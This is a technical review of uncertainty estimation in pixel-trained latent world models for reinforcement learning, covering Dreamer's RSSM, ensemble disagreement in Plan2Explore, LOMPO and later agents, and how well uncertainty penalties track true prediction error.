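# Uncertainty estimation in latent-space world models trained from pixels

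## How a world model learns from pixels, and where it can be wrong

A world model is a learned model that predicts what an agent will observe or what reward it will receive if it takes given actions. The agent may be a robot arm, a simulated walker or a program that plays video games, and it can use the model to simulate thousands of actions before taking one. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), expresses the general form as a probability distribution over the next state, next observation and reward, given the current state and an action.

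When a robot has only a camera, its world model has to infer the current state from the images and actions so far, because positions and speeds can't be read directly from an image and a single image rarely shows everything that matters. This inferred state, a learned vector or set of codes, is called the latent state. The encoder is the network that produces it from an image, and the latent dynamics is the network that predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action.

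Predicting in latent space takes little computation. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) runs 2,500 simulated futures in parallel on a single graphics processor, which is possible because none of them contains an image. However, the model's predictions, and any estimate of their reliability, are in units that have no meaning outside the model.

In Push-T, a simulated benchmark, a round pusher must move a T-shaped block across a flat surface into a goal position, and the model receives the scene as images. *Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) reports that in a frame 512 pixels wide, the bar of the T is 120 pixels long, its limbs are 30 pixels thick and the pusher is 30 pixels across. If the model places the block 10 pixels from its true position, the error is a third of a limb's thickness.

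### One frame through a Dreamer-type model

Dreamer is a series of agents that Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019. Its world model is the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) built for an earlier agent, PlaNet, in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, describe the RSSM as a dominant architecture for learning control from images.

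Suppose the pusher has just nudged the block and the camera delivers frame $o_t$, which the software shrinks to 64 by 64 pixels. Before the frame plays any part, a recurrent network has already computed a memory vector from the previous memory, the previous latent sample and the last action:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

Four distributions then make up the rest of the model:

$$
\begin{aligned}
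\text{posterior (encoder):}\quad & q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)\\
\text{prior (latent dynamics):}\quad & p(z_t \mid h_t)\\
\text{image decoder:}\quad & p(o_t \mid h_t, z_t)\\
\text{reward decoder:}\quad & p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The prior predicts $z_t$, the random part of the latent state, from memory alone. The posterior estimates $z_t$ using both memory and the new frame. On Push-T, the prior might spread over several places where the nudged block could have come to rest, and the posterior should narrow these to one. The model samples from the posterior, joins the sample to the memory, and passes both to the two decoders, which reconstruct the frame and predict the reward. DreamerV3, the 2023 version, adds a third output that predicts whether the episode continues.

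The world model in the PlaNet paper combines a deterministic memory with a random part. Hafner and colleagues argue that a purely deterministic model cannot represent several possible futures and is easy for a planner to exploit, while a purely random one has trouble carrying information over many steps. Their agent needed both parts to plan well.

Training adjusts all the networks together to maximise a lower bound on the probability of the recorded images and rewards:

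$$
\sum_t \Big( \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(o_t \mid h_t, z_t) + \log p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_q\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\big) \Big)
$$

The first term favors latent states from which the decoder can redraw the frame. In PlaNet and DreamerV2, it amounts to squared error summed over pixels, so small objects contribute little to it. In a 64-by-64 frame, the pusher is under four pixels wide and covers about 11 of the 4,096 pixels, so the decoder could redraw the frame almost perfectly from a latent state that omitted the pusher. On Push-T, the background never changes and the model soon learns it, so errors in those 11 pixels do come to matter. With a busy background, they would matter less because the background would add errors of its own. The second term favors latent states that carry whatever the reward depends on, such as the block's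 distance from its goal.

The last term subtracts the Kullback–Leibler divergence between posterior and prior, which is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows as they diverge. Hafner and colleagues explain in the DreamerV2 paper that this term pulls the prior towards the posterior, which trains the dynamics, and also pulls the posterior towards the prior. The second effect penalizes the encoder for keeping details of the frame that could not have been predicted from the memory, which pushes it to discard information.

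How much detail the model discards depends partly on the weights given to two training terms. The first pulls the predicted latent state toward the encoder's, and the second pulls the encoder's toward the prediction. DreamerV2 weights them 0.8 and 0.2. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, the DreamerV3 paper, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) use 1 and 0.1, and switch both terms off once the divergence between the two distributions falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits). They report that earlier models needed strong compression for complex 3D environments full of irrelevant detail, and weak compression for games in which single pixels can matter. Combining their weights with the cutoff lets one setting serve all their tasks, as judged by the agent's scores, though a high score doesn't establish that the model kept a detail such as a block's angle.

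### Rollouts without images

The model is useful because it can produce imagined rollouts, which are predictions over many steps that use the model's own outputs as inputs. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced the version that Dreamer uses to train a policy. The rollout begins at a latent state that the encoder produced from a recorded frame. A policy network, the actor, picks an action. The memory advances by one step, and since there is no new frame, the next latent state comes from the prior. The reward decoder then predicts the reward. This repeats for 15 steps in DreamerV2 and 16 in DreamerV3, while a second network, the critic, estimates the rewards beyond that horizon. Training then adjusts the actor to increase the predicted total reward.

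PlaNet searches for a plan at every step instead of using a policy. It draws candidate action sequences from a Gaussian distribution, rolls each one out in latent space, adds up the predicted rewards, refits the Gaussian to the best candidates and repeats the process. It then executes the plan's first action, observes the next frame and restarts the search from scratch.

In both cases, the rollout uses the encoder only for the first frame. If the encoder places the block 10 pixels too far left, the whole rollout is based on that wrong position, and nothing inside the rollout can correct it. PlaNet does replan from a new image, and a trained Dreamer policy encodes every frame as it acts. But the new image goes through the same encoder, so a systematic error recurs.

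Berger and colleagues draw the distinction that matters most for measuring reliability. In a one-step prediction, the previous latent state comes from the posterior, so a real image has just updated it, and the dynamics have to bridge a single step:

$$
z_t \sim p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_{t-1} \sim q(z_{t-1} \mid \cdot)
$$

In an imagined rollout, $z_{t-1}$ and every state before it, back to the start, are also samples from the prior. (The notation omits the memory.) The standard objective trains the dynamics only on one-step predictions, as the PlaNet paper points out. A model with perfect one-step predictions would also make perfect multi-step predictions, but the limited-capacity network that is best at one-step prediction may not be best at multi-step prediction. Hafner and colleagues tried adding a loss on multi-step predictions. It improved several other model designs,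 but the final RSSM agent did not use it.

The Dreamer papers illustrate long rollouts with decoded video, in which the model is given five real images and predicts the next 45 frames. Hafner and colleagues call the predictions accurate in the 2019 paper. But frames that look right can still be wrong by a few pixels, and a difference that small determines whether a push turns the block or slides it.

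### Borrowed encoders, missing decoders

Some world models use a pretrained encoder. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) encodes each frame with DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network pretrained on other images, and keeps its weights fixed. The latent state is a grid of feature vectors, one per image patch, and a transformer learns to predict the next grid by minimising its squared distance to the encoding of the actual next frame. A decoder is used only to let people view the predictions. To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted final latent state lies closest to it, so a misleading encoding of either the current frame or the goal can distort the plan. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) applies a similar approach to real robot arms, with a frozen video encoder and a predictor of about 300 million parameters trained on under 62 hours of robot recordings.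 In two laboratories absent from the training data, the arm reached its target position in every trial, and it grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. As Khan and Šiljak note, neither predictor outputs a distribution, so there is no built-in spread to use as a measure of uncertainty.

Other designs train their own encoder without an image decoder. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, argue that predicting raw observations far ahead is hard and does not necessarily lead to good control. Their model instead learns from its errors in predicting the next latent state, the reward and the long-run value of an action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts it among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control, though only 10 of the tasks in TD-MPC2's evaluation use camera images. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, also train without rewards. If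 the only goal is a predictable latent state, the encoder can reduce the prediction error to zero by mapping every frame to the same vector, a failure known as collapse. LeWorldModel prevents this with a second loss term that pushes the latent states to spread out in a Gaussian distribution. On Push-T, the resulting 192-number latent states contain a good deal of physical information. A small network fitted afterwards recovers the block's position from them with a correlation of 0.999 and its angle with a correlation of 0.990.

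### Three places for an error

Latent coordinates have no fixed meaning, so a latent state can't be checked directly against a true value. An encoder can still omit information, giving the same latent state to two frames that differ only in the block's angle. It can also misread a frame, as when a shadow across the table leads it to assign the latent state that in training belonged to a block 20 pixels further left. Sometimes the frame itself lacks the information. *V-JEPA 2* describes camera views in which the robot's base is out of sight, so the image does not determine which way a "forward" command will go. The team tried camera positions by hand until one worked.

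The latent dynamics can mispredict from a correct starting point. Suppose the encoder represents a block correctly and the pusher moving it stops. The model predicts that the block stops too, but the real block keeps sliding because the floor is wet.

The decoder can be wrong even when the prediction is correct. For example, a reward decoder might give a high score to a block that is at the goal position but a quarter turn from the correct orientation. DINO-WM uses distance to the goal's latent state instead of a reward decoder, and this can fail in the same way. A probe is a small decoder that researchers fit afterwards, only for measurement, to read physical quantities out of a latent state. Probes also make errors, so Khan and Šiljak report their probe's error on real frames as a floor for everything they measure with it.

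These errors can amplify or cancel one another. Suppose the encoder places the T-shaped block 10 pixels too far left and the dynamics network makes no error of its own. The pusher hits the real block at a different distance from its centre than in the model, so the real block turns while the predicted one slides, and a small position error becomes a large angle error. Errors can also cancel, since a probe trained on latent states with a constant shift can learn to correct for it.

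A world model's final output seldom shows which part of the model caused an error. When Maes and colleagues decoded LeWorldModel's rollouts of a robot arm moving a cube, the general scene came out well but the angle of the gripper did not. They attribute this to detail that the latent state fails to preserve, but the picture alone would fit a fault in the dynamics or the decoder equally well. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) distinguishes variables that are missing from the latent state from variables that are present but updated wrongly by the dynamics. A single error score mixes the two.

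### Uncertainty, error and shift

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the standard definitions. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness, as in a coin toss, and is irreducible. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more information can remove it. In their example, someone who doesn't speak Swahili may be as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as they are about how a coin will land, but they can look the word up in a dictionary. On Push-T, a motor that jitters at random produces aleatoric uncertainty about where the block ends up. A corner of the table that the training data hardly covers produces epistemic uncertainty, which more recordings from that corner would reduce.

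Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on the inputs. If two blocks look identical but one is heavier, the result of a push cannot be predicted from a single frame, however many pushes the training data contains. A few earlier frames in which the block is already moving can remove much of that uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show the same effect with two classes of data points that overlap until a second feature separates them, and *JUCAL* (2026) likewise treats extra measurements as a way to reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

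The dynamics network in a latent world model receives only the encoder's output. If the encoder drops the block's angle, the dynamics network can only model the angle's effects as noise, even though the angle is visible in the image. A measure of epistemic uncertainty in the dynamics therefore need not rise.

Error comes in two versions as well. With $\hat z_{t+1}$ for the predicted latent state, $s_{t+1}$ for the true physical state and $g$ for a decoder or probe,

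$$
\text{latent error} = \big\|\hat z_{t+1} - \mathrm{enc}(o_{t+1})\big\|, \qquad
\text{physical error} = \big\|g(\hat z_{t+1}) - s_{t+1}\big\|
$$

Latent error is the distance between the predicted latent and the encoding of the real next image, so it can be computed without the true state. Physical error is measured in pixels of block displacement, or centimetres on a real table, and requires a simulator or a measuring instrument. The encoder produces both the starting point of the prediction and the target it is compared with, so anything the encoder leaves out is missing from both. In the extreme case, called collapse, latent error is zero even though the latent contains no information about the block. Even without collapse, the improvement in one error does not measure the improvement in the other. In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) trained latent models to predict the difference that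 an action makes. They report a 28.4% cut in the latent error of that predicted difference, on a LeWorldModel, and a 13.5% cut in its physical error, on natural action sequences.

The world can also depart from the training data in two ways. An appearance shift changes how things look but not the physics, as when someone dims the lamp or repaints the block. A dynamics shift changes how the world responds to actions, whether or not it looks different. For instance, with enough friction between pusher and block, the pusher grips and the block travels without turning. A slippery floor can look identical to an ordinary one in a still frame, so the change shows only in motion across several frames. An unseen shove can't be anticipated even from several frames. The two kinds of shift can coincide, since a wet floor is both shiny and slippery. An appearance shift does physical harm only if it causes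 errors in the encoder or the later networks, so a useful warning signal would stay low when a dimmed lamp leaves the predictions sound and rise when a slippery floor makes them wrong.

The surest way to check a prediction is to wait for the next image and measure the mismatch between prediction and observation, called surprise. A planner comparing imagined pushes cannot do this because the images it would need do not exist yet. The usual substitute is ensemble disagreement, the spread among the predictions of several separately initialised dynamics predictors given the same latent state and action. All of them take their input from one encoder, so none can recover information that the encoder has lost. Agents that use ensemble disagreement treat a rollout as reliable when the spread is small. Whether they should depends on whether a signal computed in latent space indicates how wrong the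 model is about the world, which the training objective does not settle.

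## Ensembles of latent predictors and the agents built on them

Two papers from 2020 brought ensemble disagreement into world models trained from images. In *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching situations where the predictors disagree, whereas Rafailov, Yu and colleagues penalised an agent for doing so in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Images with Latent Space Models*. Later agents mostly use one of these two approaches, and at least one uses both.

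### Plan2Explore: disagreement as a reward

Plan2Explore, the agent built by Sekar and colleagues, first explores without a task. It then receives a reward function, such as one for walking or flipping over, and has to solve the task with little or no further data. During exploration, it is rewarded for novelty instead. Earlier "curiosity" agents measured novelty by surprise, so they could detect a novel situation only after visiting it. Plan2Explore can compute the ensemble's disagreement for imagined states, which lets it steer towards novel situations before visiting them.

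The world model is the RSSM, and its encoder turns each 64-by-64 frame into an embedding $e_t$ of 1,024 numbers. Next to the RSSM are five small networks, called heads, with two hidden layers each. The procedure is a loop:

1. Train the world model on all the data so far, which at the start is a few episodes of random actions.
2. Train each head to predict the next embedding $e_{t+1}$ from the latent state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$, with squared error as the loss. The heads have different initial weights and see the data in different orders.
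3. Train an exploration policy in imagined rollouts, with the variance of the heads' predictions as its only reward.
4. Run that policy in the real environment, add the recordings to the data, and start again.

With $\mu_k$ for the prediction of head $k$ and $\bar\mu$ for the average over all $K$ heads, the reward is

$$D(s_t,a_t)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\mu_k(s_t,a_t)-\bar\mu(s_t,a_t)\big)^2$$

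A small example has three heads and an embedding of two numbers instead of 1,024. The agent compares two pushes on Push-T, one in the middle of the table, where it has plenty of data, and one in a corner it has hardly visited.

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Mean | Variance of each number | Average variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | (0.50, 0.20) | (0.52, 0.19) | (0.48, 0.21) | (0.50, 0.20) | 0.0004, 0.0001 | 0.00025 |
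| Corner | (0.60, 0.10) | (0.90, 0.10) | (0.30, 0.40) | (0.60, 0.20) | 0.09, 0.03 | 0.06 |

Sekar and colleagues multiply the disagreement by 10,000, which here gives rewards of 2.5 and 600, so the policy goes to the corner. After enough pushes there, the heads have all trained on the same outcomes, their predictions converge and the reward shrinks.

The reward calculation doesn't use the real embedding. If the real embedding after the push in the middle were (0.80, 0.20), all three heads would be wrong by about 0.3, and the reward would still be 2.5.

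Disagreement also handles randomness better than surprise does. If the motor jitters, the next frame stays unpredictable however much data the agent collects, so an agent that seeks surprise can get stuck watching the jitter. Heads trained with squared error all converge on the average outcome, and their disagreement goes to zero. Sekar and colleagues connect this to information gain, the amount that the next embedding would reveal about the best weights $w$ for a predictor:

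$$I(e_{t+1};w\mid s_t,a_t)=H(e_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)-H(e_{t+1}\mid w,s_t,a_t)$$

The first entropy is the total uncertainty about the next embedding. The second is the uncertainty from noise, which would remain even if the weights were known. Because the heads assume the same fixed noise everywhere, the second term is constant, and the agent gains the most information where the heads' predictions differ most. The first term has no closed form, so the agent approximates it with the variance of the heads' predictions.

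Sekar and colleagues tested the agent on 20 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which involve controlling simulated bodies such as pendulums, walkers and a running cheetah and are scored from 0 to 1,000. The agent explored for 3.5 million steps, then trained a policy for each task entirely inside its model. Its average score was 564, compared with 342 when exploration used random actions and 489 when the same base agent explored with a surprise reward. Dreamer, which received the task reward throughout, averaged 695.

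Results varied considerably by task. Random exploration beat Plan2Explore on four of the 20 tasks, including one that involves turning a spinner to a target (464 against 271). Surprise beat Plan2Explore on eight, and about half of Plan2Explore's overall lead over surprise comes from a single task, swinging up a pendulum (793 against 57). Each figure is based on three training runs.

In a second test, the agents explored for a million steps and then received the task reward for 150,000 steps. Plan2Explore averaged 644 over eight tasks. A variant that used the same disagreement signal but could look only one step beyond the recorded states averaged 259. Both agents measured uncertainty the same way, so the gap comes from how they used it.

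### LOMPO: disagreement as a penalty

Rafailov and colleagues worked on offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try actions out. A policy trained inside a world model tends to find actions that have better results in the model than in reality, and no new data corrects the model. An earlier method called MOPO, designed for tasks in which the agent reads the physical state directly, addresses this by subtracting an estimate of the model's uncertainty from every imagined reward. A theorem supports the subtraction if the estimate is at least as large as a bound on the model's real error. Computing such an estimate requires knowing the true dynamics, so practical methods use a substitute.

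LOMPO, an algorithm by Rafailov and colleagues, uses disagreement in latent space. It replaces the RSSM's single prior network with $K$ transition networks $T_1,\dots,T_K$, which share the encoder and the recurrent memory. Each training step picks one of these networks at random and moves its prediction towards the posterior. Because all the networks are trained towards the same posterior, their predictions are in the same coordinates. Training takes no more computation than it would for a single network, because each step uses only one.

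In an imagined rollout, a randomly chosen network supplies the next latent state $s_t$, and the reward becomes

$$\tilde r_t=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} r\big(s_t^{(i)},a_t\big)\;-\;\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_i\big[\log T_i(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\big]$$

The first part averages the predicted reward over a sample $s_t^{(i)}$ from each network. The second part is a penalty equal to a weight $\lambda$ times the variance of the log-likelihoods that the networks assign to a state produced by one of them. Rafailov and colleagues chose this penalty because it reflects differences in the networks' predicted spreads as well as in their means. But the log-likelihood of a Gaussian falls with the squared distance from its mean divided by its variance, so a network that predicts a very narrow spread can cause a huge penalty even when the state is close to that network's predicted mean.

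The experiments compared LOMPO with a similar latent agent that had no penalty and with behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. The "replay" data come from early in an agent's training, the "mixed" data from later in its training, and the "expert" data from a finished policy.

| Task | Data | LOMPO | No penalty | Cloning |
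|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | replay | 74.9 | 44.7 | 5.3 |
| Walker | mixed | 91.7 | 76.3 | 15.6 |
| Walker | expert | 75.8 | 24.5 | 11.8 |
| Turning a valve | replay | 71.8 | 72.4 | 11.7 |
| Turning a valve | mixed | 100.4 | 96.2 | 27.6 |
| Turning a valve | expert | 99.2 | 90.8 | 25.2 |
| Flipping a pen | replay | 82.8 | 5.2 | 46.7 |
| Flipping a pen | mixed | 94.6 | 0.0 | 41.8 |
| Flipping a pen | expert | 96.1 | 0.2 | 45.4 |
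| Opening a door | mixed | 95.7 | 0.0 | 72.2 |
| Opening a door | expert | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.4 |

The penalty has almost no effect on the valve task but is decisive on the pen task. In both tasks, the agent receives the hand's joint readings as well as images. When trained on expert recordings of the door task, LOMPO fails completely, while plain imitation nearly matches the expert. Rafailov and colleagues call this failure a well-known problem of dynamics models that learn from narrow data.

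Rafailov and colleagues also tested LOMPO on a real robot arm, which had to find a drawer's handle and push the drawer shut, after training on 1,000 recordings from another project. LOMPO closed the drawer in 19 of 25 attempts, and the three rival methods never did. In five more attempts the arm hooked the handle and pushed but left the drawer slightly open. The researchers suspect that the reward classifier, which was trained on 200 labelled images, classified a nearly closed drawer as closed. If they are right, the error was in the classifier, which LOMPO's penalty does not cover because it compares only transition networks.

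*Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2022) later tested LOMPO on a benchmark with a wider range of data types. On expert recordings of the walker, LOMPO scored 5.3 out of 100, while behaviour cloning scored 91.5. The LOMPO paper's own expert data are more varied. Their episode returns have a standard deviation of 82 points on the 1,000-point scale, compared with 12 in the benchmark's expert data. The LOMPO data thus contain many more near misses and odd states, from which a model can learn what happens when things go wrong.

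The benchmark paper also introduces a simpler agent, Offline DV2, which adds an ensemble to DreamerV2 and penalises the squared differences between the members' predictions and their mean. It beat LOMPO on all three of LOMPO's own walker datasets, by 76.3 to 61.3 on the replay data and by smaller, noisier margins on the other two. Offline DV2 also has a newer world model, so the improvement can't be attributed to the penalty alone. On the benchmark's expert data it did as badly as LOMPO, scoring 4.8 on the walker, and Lu and colleagues report that the uncertainty penalty was uninformative there. This failure matters because, when the recordings show only competent behaviour, almost any mistake takes the agent outside them, which is what the penalty is supposed to warn of.

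### Ensembling the dynamics, or adding heads

The most thorough ensemble would consist of several complete world models, each with its own encoder. Rafailov and colleagues note that ensembles of visual models need considerable memory and computing time. They also require all members to share one latent space, which separately trained encoders would not provide. Two encoders can give the same scene unrelated coordinates, so the distance between their latent predictions would not measure how much the models disagree. One would have to compare decoded frames or predicted rewards instead.

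LOMPO and Offline DV2 duplicate only the networks that produce the prior. This makes the uncertainty estimate more faithful to the model, because the networks whose disagreement is measured also generate the rollouts. In LOMPO's scheme, however, each network trains on only about one step in $K$, and the designer has to build the ensemble in from the start.

Plan2Explore's heads are small, train in parallel, and could be attached to a finished world model, which works without them. However, their disagreement measures uncertainty in their own predictions, while the agent acts on the predictions of a different network, the RSSM. Because the heads and the RSSM learn from the same recordings, they will often be inaccurate in the same situations, but this isn't guaranteed. If the heads have learned a certain kind of push well and the RSSM has learned it badly, the disagreement will be low even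 though the rollout is wrong.

Disagreement between the heads also measures uncertainty only one step at a time. If an imagined block has ended up on the wrong side of the table, in a region the data cover well, the heads' predictions will agree for every later push, and the rest of the rollout will look reliable.

Designers also have to decide what the heads should predict. Sekar and colleagues tried the RSSM's memory, its random part and both together, but chose the image embedding because it gave better returns, rather than because it made disagreement follow the prediction error most closely. They suspect that the advantage comes from the larger networks needed for 1,024 outputs. Designers can also measure the spread in different ways. For example, robot safety filters such as UNISafe use the Jensen–Rényi divergence to compare the members' whole distributions.

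Neither design covers the encoder, which all the members still share.

### Agents from 2025 and 2026

One of the two uses from 2020 attracts the agent to uncertain states, and the other repels it. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, AAAI 2026) combines them in one agent. It adds five heads to DreamerV3, again with the next image embedding as the target, and uses their disagreement to locate the "knowledge boundary", the limit of the region in which the model's predictions are reliable.

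A share of the disagreement goes into the reward, so that the agent explores. The agent also discards some of its imagined rollouts before learning from them. For every step $t$ of the rollout, the software keeps a running mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of the disagreement $u_t$, and it flags a state if

$$u_t > \mu_t + 2\sigma_t$$

The method discards the whole rollout if at least a quarter of its states are flagged. Liu and colleagues observed that disagreement grows with depth on all four of their benchmarks, so the means have to be separate for each step. A single threshold would mostly flag late steps. A variant they tried with pooled statistics earned less reward.

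The agent drove 502 metres on average in a highway task in the driving simulator CARLA, against 391 for plain DreamerV3. It averaged 608 against 457 on six control tasks and beat DreamerV3 on all five Atari games in the comparison. Liu and colleagues picked the control tasks and Atari games because DreamerV3 does poorly on them, so the margins there are probably larger than they would be on other tasks. The agent's crash intensity in CARLA was worse than DreamerV3's, at 3,064 against 2,449, though the two are about equal per metre driven.

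Exploration alone and filtering alone each improved on DreamerV3 in the driving task, and the combination was best. Liu and colleagues call the discarded rollouts hallucinated, but they report no measurement of whether those rollouts were less accurate than the ones they kept. The filter also uses a relative threshold, flagging a rollout only if its disagreement stands out from that of others at the same depth. An error that raised disagreement equally in all of them would therefore raise the running mean and eventually go unflagged.

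Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *InDRiVE*, stay closer to Plan2Explore. Their agent explores one CARLA town for 500,000 steps with disagreement as its only reward, then drives in a second town without further training. It has eight heads, which predict the probabilities of DreamerV3's discrete latent codes. Its success rate was 75.7% in the first town and 73.2% in the second. Two rival novelty rewards on the same backbone fell much further. One, based on prediction error, dropped from 62.6% to 48.6%, and the other, random network distillation, dropped from 68.6% to 55.8%. (Random network distillation measures how badly a network imitates a second, randomly initialised one.)

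InDRiVE's agent is rewarded only for finding disagreement, yet it learns to stay in its lane, partly because an episode ends at the first collision or lane crossing and the agent then stops collecting reward. In the paper's formulas, the disagreement reward is a plain variance, which is never negative, so extra time on the road can only add to the agent's total. The two rewards it is compared with have their running mean subtracted, so they are often negative, and a crash can spare the agent further losses. Some of InDRiVE's advantage could come from this difference in sign.

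After 10,000 further steps with a task reward, the differences shrank. In the second town, InDRiVE succeeded in 94.8% of collision-avoidance runs, compared with 88.8% for random network distillation. Random network distillation was slightly ahead on lane following, at 95.0% to InDRiVE's 93.7%.

InDRiVE also gives its encoder an easy task. Its camera images are segmentation maps, in which the simulator has already coloured every pixel by category, such as road or vehicle, so the images contain no shadows or glare.

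Du, Song and colleagues, in *ELVIS*, presented at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in 2026, leave the dynamics alone and build an ensemble of critics, which estimate future reward. They give two reasons. Critics avoid the cost of maintaining uncertainty estimates inside the RSSM, and their spread is in units of reward, which is what the planner compares. The agent computes the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of the critics' estimates at each imagined state and combines them into a score, $\mu_t+\beta\sigma_t$. The score sets a weight $\lambda_t$ between 0 and 1, and this weight enters the estimated return:

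$$G_t=\hat r_t+\gamma\big((1-\lambda_t)\,\mu_{t+1}+\lambda_t\,G_{t+1}\big)$$

Here $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. When the score is low, the agent relies on the rest of the rollout. A high score at step $t$ makes $\lambda_t$ small, which shortens the agent's effective horizon because it relies on the critics' average for the next state instead.

ELVIS ranked first or second on each of 14 image-based control tasks against DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2. Du and colleagues then tested it on a robot that sprays sand onto a surface while dust hides much of the view. Over five trials, the finished surface had a roughness of 2.2 mm, compared with 9.3 mm for DreamerV3 and 16.3 mm for TD-MPC2. Unlike those two methods, ELVIS combines a recurrent memory with online planning, so the sand results don't isolate the effect of its critics.

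The ablation on the 14 tasks comes closer. Replacing the varying $\lambda_t$ with a fixed $\lambda$ lowered performance a lot. But the score includes the critics' mean as well as their spread, so a high predicted reward changes $\lambda_t$ even when the spread is zero. Testing an agent with $\beta=0$ would show how much the spread contributes.

Wong (2026), in *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models*, lets a Dreamer-type agent follow several sampled latent states, called particles, through each imagined rollout. In a small game where the agent flees three predators that switch at random between two strategies, using two particles improved the average score from −9.21 to −8.79, where 0 is perfect. The particles all come from one model, so their spread reflects the predators' randomness. To capture epistemic uncertainty, Wong's fuller version adds an ensemble of priors and favours rollouts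 on which they disagree, but the ensemble produced almost no signal.

The members of that ensemble quickly became nearly identical, and removing the term changed little. The fuller version scored far worse than plain Dreamer, which Wong attributes mainly to the way it selects rollouts by their predicted value. Wong treats the ensemble's collapse as a failure and suggests giving each member its own optimiser and different training episodes. The collapse may have been a failure, but the members of a sound ensemble should also come to agree in a simple game with plenty of data. Distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing the ensemble's disagreement with the model's actual errors, which the paper does not do.

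### What a higher return can prove

All of these results are task scores. A higher score is good evidence that a signal is useful to a particular agent, but it doesn't establish whether the signal measures prediction error. This is clearest in exploration, which works if the reward is larger where new data would help. The reward's scale doesn't matter much, and neither do many individual mistakes, because a wasted trip uses up a few episodes and the next round of training corrects the reward. Surprise, a different quantity from disagreement, did better than disagreement on eight of Plan2Explore's 20 tasks.

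An uncertainty penalty has to meet a higher standard in principle, but it can also raise the agent's score for a reason unrelated to model error. LOMPO trains its policy on equal parts recorded and imagined transitions, and penalises only the imagined ones. Even a constant penalty would therefore make recorded behaviour look better than imagined behaviour and keep the policy close to it. This caution often helps a lot in offline learning, so a comparison with an unpenalised agent can't show whether a gain comes from caution or from a penalty that accurately tracks model error.

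The right control would be an agent with an uninformative penalty of the same average size, for example one that shuffles the disagreement values among the imagined states. For Liu and colleagues' filter, it would be an agent that discards the same number of rollouts at random. Neither paper reports such a test. The closest comparisons are the fixed $\lambda$ in ELVIS and the pooled thresholds of Liu and colleagues, and the latter suggest that it matters which rollouts the agent discards.

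Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared penalties with true error in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained ensembles on recordings of two simulated runners, HalfCheetah and Hopper, computed six penalties for each prediction, and took the true next state from the simulator. In the first test, the models predicted data from policies other than the one they had trained on. For the second, harder test, the team trained policies inside the models without any penalty, picked the five whose imagined returns were most inflated, and replayed each of their imagined steps in the simulator.

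The table gives the rank correlation between penalty and true error for four of the six penalties. A value of 1 means the penalty ranks the predictions exactly in order of true error, and 0 means it gives no information about that order. MOReL is another offline method from 2020.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other data | Hopper, other data | HalfCheetah, inflated policies | Hopper, inflated policies |
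|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the whole ensemble | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Largest gap between two members (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Largest noise any member predicts (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods (LOMPO) | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

Simple measures of spread do fairly well, though less so on HalfCheetah's inflated policies, the kind a penalty is meant to catch. MOPO's penalty does nearly as well, although it doesn't measure disagreement. LOMPO's penalty is nearly useless on HalfCheetah.

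That result is hard to reconcile with LOMPO's scores, such as 82.8 against 5.2 on the pen. Lu and colleagues suggest that likelihoods are very sensitive, and that Rafailov and colleagues designed the penalty for a latent space in which training keeps the dynamics well behaved. The penalty may track the error better in that space, or it may track it poorly there too and LOMPO succeeds because it is cautious. The published experiments are consistent with both explanations.

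The team also tested how well the penalties detected sudden large errors. For the worst 1% of steps, the ensemble's standard deviation reached an average precision of 0.25, compared with 0.09 for LOMPO's penalty and about 0.01 for a random score. Very roughly, a precision of 0.25 means that one in four flagged steps had a large error. All the better penalties detected wrong dynamics more accurately than distance from the training data. This makes sense, because a model can predict correctly in states absent from its training data.

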